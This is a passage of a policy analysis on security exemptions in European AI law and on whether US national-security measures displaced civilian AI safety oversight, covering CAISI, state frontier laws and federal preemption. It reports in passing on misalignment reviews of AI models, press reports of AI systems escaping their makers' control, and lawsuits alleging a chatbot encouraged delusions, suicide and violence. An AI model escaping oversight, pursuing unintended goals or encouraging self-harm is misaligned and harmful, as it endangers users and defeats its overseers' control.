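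The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has a similar exemption. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Britain, the United States and the EU signed the convention in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence completely. The exemption for national security is more limited. A country need not apply the convention to its national security activities, but they must still be consistent with international human rights law and respect the country's own democratic institutions.

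Governments had practical reasons to want these exemptions. An intelligence service cannot publish details of a system without helping the people under surveillance, and many states would probably have refused to sign a treaty that governed their armies. The European Convention on Human Rights and national statutes still apply to security agencies. But those laws mostly lack the AI Act's specific duties, such as checking training data for bias or keeping technical records, and a security agency's mistake can deprive someone of liberty or life.

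### One system, three users

Suppose a Dutch company sells a system that matches faces in recorded video against a database of photographs. It is built on a general-purpose model that the model's developer also sells to ordinary businesses.

| User | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry looks for enemy fighters in drone footage | Does not apply | Does not apply |
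| Police look for a robber in footage from a shop | Applies, as a high-risk use | Applies |
| A contractor does both jobs | Applies to the police work, and to the system itself if the company sells it for both purposes | Same as for the client |

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the police will generally need authorisation from a court or similar independent body, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They will not need it for the initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The ministry needs no such authorisation under the Act, even if it uses the same software with the same error rate.

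The contractor's position depends on the word "exclusively". A system sold for both military and police work is not exclusively military, so the Dutch company must make it comply with the Act. The ministry can still use that system without following the Act's rules for users. The company could instead sell a separate military version that never went through the Act's checks. If one of the contractor's employees then ran even one police search on the military version, the Act would cover that use, because temporary use for law enforcement is enough according to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its start).

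A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has duties under the Act for that model, even if one of its customers is a defence ministry.

Terrorism is the hardest case because it is both a crime and a threat to national security. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, can also conduct criminal investigations. Its officers might use the same AI system first to watch a suspected terrorist cell, which looks like national security, and later to gather evidence for a trial, which looks like law enforcement. The Act would probably apply only to the later use, even if the officers, software and suspects were the same. The French government, which would have an interest in the outcome, would be the first to decide how to classify each use.

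A court might not accept that answer. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The case was about rules requiring telecommunications companies to keep customers' data, and the judges relied partly on the fact that private companies had to carry out those duties. The AI Act's exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so a court may have less room to reason the same way.

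## Whether security policy displaces civilian safety oversight

The security exemptions in European law still let civilian authorities regulate everyone else. But a government preoccupied with security might neglect civilian safety oversight. This oversight consists of public rules, testing and enforcement on AI harms by bodies that are outside the military and intelligence agencies and whose actions people can see and challenge.

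The argument that security policy has displaced civilian safety oversight in the United States goes roughly as follows. Staff, money and political attention for AI are limited, and they have moved to security. Security testing covers a narrow set of harms, and it is secret, so outsiders cannot challenge the results. Meanwhile, the civilian testing body and state laws have grown weaker. The public is therefore less protected overall, even if hacking has become harder.

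Each of these claims could be true even if security policy is not the cause. The Trump administration opposed AI regulation well before it worried about AI hacking, and that opposition could explain much of the record.

### Money, staff and influence

CAISI, the civilian body that tests frontier models, has always had a small budget. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, the last appropriation gave $1.85 billion to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. That included $55 million for AI research, of which $10 million was for CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million a year by adding half of a two-year loan. It also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing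 power.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's, apparently because it leaves out the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns it, or $26 million for a minimal version.

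The administration wants to increase CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). This suggests that security agencies are not taking CAISI's money. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14 percent. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reports. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Congress may provide much less, since a House spending ceiling limited Obernolte's bill on CAISI to $20 million.

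Most of the extra money requested for CAISI would pay for security work. The Institute for Progress says the request is for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the US and abroad. CAISI would grow without regaining the responsibility for individual rights that it lost in 2025.

There is better evidence that CAISI has lost influence. Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of pre-release review. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. By Transformer's account, the most influential people were political figures such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI czar David Sacks, along with several business leaders. Intelligence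 agencies hardly appear in this account, so CAISI's experts seem to have lost influence mainly to political figures.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director, NIST Chief Raman to Serve*).

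By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The turnover looks more like ordinary political interference than a shift of resources to security, because security agencies also benefit from a competent CAISI.

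### Harms inside and outside the review

The classified test under Executive Order 14409 measures only hacking ability. CAISI's remit is broader, but it still centres on national security.

| Harm | Classified review | CAISI's remit | Main civilian check in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Covered | Covered | State frontier laws, for catastrophic cases |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not covered | Covered | State frontier laws, for catastrophic cases |
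| Loss of control | Not covered | Not among the main risks named in 2025 | State frontier laws, for catastrophic cases; outside evaluators |
| Harm to consumers and children | Not covered | Not a focus | Lawsuits by states and users |
| Discrimination | Not covered | Not a focus | Civil rights law and some state AI laws |
| Lost or worse jobs | Not covered | Not covered | Employment law |

Like security agencies, OpenAI has defined safety narrowly. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the company's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation limited the term to catastrophic risks. The proposal left out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, which the institute describes as the harms behind most AI regulation. The institute calls this choice defensible but convenient for developers, because it leaves much of the burden to the government.

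Pre-release testing is also poorly suited to some of these harms. A week of testing can show whether a model can break into a simulated bank, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs, because that depends on what employers do with the model. Leaving employment out of the review does workers little harm if another part of government deals with it.

**Loss of control** is a more serious omission. A model can work against its developer's intentions without being good enough at hacking to reach the NSA's threshold. The most informative recent assessment of this risk is *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend).

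METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

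The review shows that outside evaluators can still examine a question that the classified test leaves out, and publish an unflattering answer. But METR saw the withheld examples because Anthropic chose to share them, and METR cannot order the company to change anything. The review's reassurance may also not last, because it depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities.

The White House has responded to worries about loss of control with industry self-regulation, rather than oversight by a civilian regulator or a security agency. In late September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). CBS News described the controls as "morally binding" (2026, *Trump and major AI executives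 sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the Associated Press reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

**Harm to consumers and children** has led to the most active civilian enforcement. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen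 private suits.

The suits are good evidence that the security policy of 2026 did not stop civilian enforcement. States have long sued companies for misleading customers, and they don't need a federal testing body or a new AI law to do it. However, these suits come after the alleged harm and may take years. A state can use them to punish a company for what its chatbot told a teenager, but they are a poor substitute for testing the chatbot beforehand.

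### Secrecy and the halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI used to publish some of its test results. It reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June the administration stopped it from publishing such reports, according to Transformer.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt within weeks. He wrote in *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that CAISI's findings had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. The letter cites a 9 June Wall Street Journal report headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". If the headline is right about the reason, the halt is the most direct evidence that security policy displaced civilian work. The administration does not seem to have explained the halt publicly, and Congress was still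 asking about it in August.

The classified review doesn't replace those reports. Budd points out that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The director also sets the review's threshold and decides whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. If the NSA wrongly decided that a dangerous model fell below the threshold, the public would probably learn of the error only after an attack.

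The government could keep a test's questions secret and still publish the results. In October, Scale AI released results from DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale withheld the test data so that models could not learn the answers, but reported how about 30 frontier models performed. The models averaged about 50 percent accuracy, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

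DualChem shows that publication did not stop completely, although Scale, not the government, released the results. DualChem also reflects the focus on security, because the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national-security area to start with.

Publishing a model's hacking score could tell criminals which model to use. This is a good reason to delay the results for an unreleased closed model while the developer fixes its safeguards, but a weaker reason to withhold results for DeepSeek's open-weight models, which criminals can download and test themselves. A hospital choosing a model is less likely to have the staff to test it.

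### The state frontier laws

Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were followed by Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, less than four weeks after the order against Anthropic. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*, describe SB 315's yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws.

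| Law | Signed | In force | Independent audit | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

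The laws are otherwise very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026). Large developers must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. California generally gives them 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, while New York gives them 72 hours. State attorneys general can seek the penalties in court, and in Illinois only the attorney general can do so, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

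These laws can affect users in other states because developers usually offer the same model nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

But the standard is not very demanding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. If a developer publishes a plan that calls for one day of testing for loss of control, and then does that testing, it has probably followed its own rules. An auditor who checks only for compliance might find nothing wrong.

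The laws also leave out many of the harms that the federal review does not cover. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encouraged 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations might not meet that definition. Civilian lawmakers chose this narrow scope, so it is hard to blame security agencies for it.

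### Federal attempts to override state law

Efforts in Congress to restrict state AI laws began before the security measures of 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing those laws. Republicans looked for another way to pass such a ban that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed.

The President then acted without Congress in December 2025, ordering the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission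 (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting parts of a law like Colorado's.

EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the President nor the FTC has the power to override state law. By late November, none of these attempts had become a statute, and no court seems to have ruled on the FTC's theory.

Federal pressure may still have led Colorado to replace its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the December order had singled out. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. Before any court ruled, the legislature passed a replacement based mainly on notices, which the governor signed in May 2026. EPIC says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

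Colorado is probably the best example of security language helping to weaken a civilian rule, because the December order appealed to a race with America's adversaries. But businesses had objected to Colorado's law from the start, and the state had already postponed it in 2025. The state might have weakened the law even without federal pressure.

The dispute in Congress has narrowed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, included a three-year pre-emption clause, which would limit state law. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override the state frontier laws, but quotes an opponent, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who says it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Transformer writes that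 the clause was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing.

The FRONTIER Act, from the same sponsors, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers, but only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes this limit on states as matching what the federal law itself would regulate. The bill would preserve generally applicable law and protections for minors, so suits like those against OpenAI could probably continue.

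Trahan's November revision would go further and allow any state law more protective than the federal one. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 72 hours. A state could then require them within 24 hours but could not allow 15 days. It is less clear whether a state could require reports within 24 hours but exempt more companies, because someone would have to decide whether that law was more protective overall.

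The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override state law before federal testing methods exist, leaving a period with neither. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let federal law override state law only for a specific function that a strong federal system had already taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. It wants states to remain free to legislate outside cybersecurity, loss of control, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. Under this approach, a clear definition of security would protect civilian rules by limiting the area the federal government could claim.

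Democrats will probably have more influence over the outcome next year. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) says they are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and predicts that the election will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### The case that security concerns helped

Supporters of the security approach can point out that there was little federal oversight before it. President Biden's 2023 order had set up a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The Trump administration discarded that scheme in January 2025 as part of its campaign against regulation, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Nothing comparable replaced it at the federal level for more than a year.

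Within about two months of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, an administration that had rejected regulation set up a review of frontier models. Arguments about discrimination or consumer protection had not persuaded it to do anything similar, so without a security review in June 2026, there would probably have been no federal review at all.

Security agencies also know things that a civilian body cannot easily learn. The NSA studies how foreign intelligence services break into computer systems, and it has classified information about their targets and methods. Budd wanted CAISI to keep publishing, but he also praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the two work together. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to need partners such as the Energy and Homeland Security departments for tests involving weapons.

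Political attention may also grow in a crisis. On 25 June, less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Transformer attributes some of the interest in a stronger CAISI to fears about hacking and the chaotic response to Mythos. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, asks Congress to increase CAISI's funding and protect its mission from political turnover. Lawmakers who first became interested in AI because of hacking may later support rules on other harms.

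This is a strong case against the claim that security policy simply pushes out civilian oversight, but a weaker defence of how the government has used its security powers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June order arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or agreed thresholds.

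The sociologist Alondra Nelson, quoted by Just Security, describes the administration's policy as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement". She means that the government regulates AI through tools such as trade restrictions, industrial policy and immigration controls. Her description fits the evidence fairly well. But export controls offer little recourse to someone harmed by a chatbot, and the public usually has less say over them than over ordinary regulations.

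### Sharing one testing body

Civilian and security agencies could also share testers. The Federation of American Scientists proposes two ways to add outside checks to the review under Executive Order 14409.

One option is to have federally funded research centres assess models. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, are nonprofit organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. They would report their findings to the agencies, which would still make the final decision. If the NSA disagreed with a centre's assessment, there would at least be a second expert opinion on file.

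The second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners" after consulting the NSA and CISA. A rural hospital could then see whether it qualified, and critics could check whether the government had favoured a political ally.

The research centres would not depend on AI developers for money, unlike the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. But under the proposal, the assessors would be chosen by the Defense Department, which has been in court with Anthropic all year. An assessor that relied on the department for contracts might hesitate to clear an Anthropic model. Having CAISI appoint or supervise the assessors would reduce this problem, though CAISI also has trouble with political interference.

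Sharing testers would also not widen the review by itself, because the research centres would still test only for hacking unless someone asked them to test for other harms. It would help if CAISI could use the same staff and computers for public tests of other risks, such as loss of control. The NSA could keep the classified results, and CAISI could publish the rest.

Britain already does something similar. Its AI Security Institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and last year it appointed a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director, according to Transformer. It also studies loss of control and publishes research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not disclose, but the British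 institute has done useful public work despite its closeness to the intelligence services.

### Evidence that would show displacement

A decline in civilian oversight while security agencies gained power would not be enough to show displacement. The decline would have to follow the security policy and be linked to it, for example because officials moved staff from civilian oversight to security work or cited security as the reason for stopping civilian work. The evidence would be stronger if civilian oversight held up better in places with less security policy.

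| Event | Timing | Known or reported reason | Evidence of displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of federal red-team reporting | January 2025, before the security measures | Opposition to regulation | No |
| CAISI's narrower remit | June 2025 | Focus on national security, and opposition to regulation | Some |
| Removal of CAISI's director | April 2026, before the review existed | Partly dislike of Anthropic | Little |
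| Colorado's weaker law | May 2026 | Business opposition, lawsuits and federal pressure | Some |
| CAISI's smaller role in release decisions | June 2026 | Executive order gave the main roles to other agencies | Fairly good |
| Halt to CAISI's reports | June 2026 | National-security concerns, according to press reports | Good |
| Illinois law and suits against OpenAI | July and October 2026 | Concern about catastrophic and consumer harm | No, this is evidence against |

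Security policy therefore appears to have displaced civilian safety oversight within CAISI, but mostly not elsewhere. There is little sign that security agencies took CAISI's money, and the states have become more active since June. If publication stopped for some other reason, such as a dispute inside the Commerce Department, the case for displacement would be much weaker even within CAISI.

Britain's experience suggests that displacement is avoidable. Britain also turned its institute towards security and away from work on bias, but the institute kept its experts, a much larger budget than CAISI's and the freedom to publish. The American problems seem to come more from CAISI's weak legal position and the White House's willingness to interfere with it than from treating AI as a security matter.

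It is harder to say whether the American public is less protected overall, because the answer depends on the date used for comparison. Since 2024, the federal government has lost a reporting scheme and a testing body with a broader remit. Since early 2026, it has gained a review of hacking abilities but lost CAISI's published reports. Protection against consumer harm and discrimination still depends mainly on the states.

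Better evidence should be available within the next year. If CAISI receives its larger budget and still publishes nothing, a shortage of money will no longer explain why. A successful federal lawsuit against SB 53 on national-security grounds would be much stronger evidence than anything so far that security policy was displacing state law.
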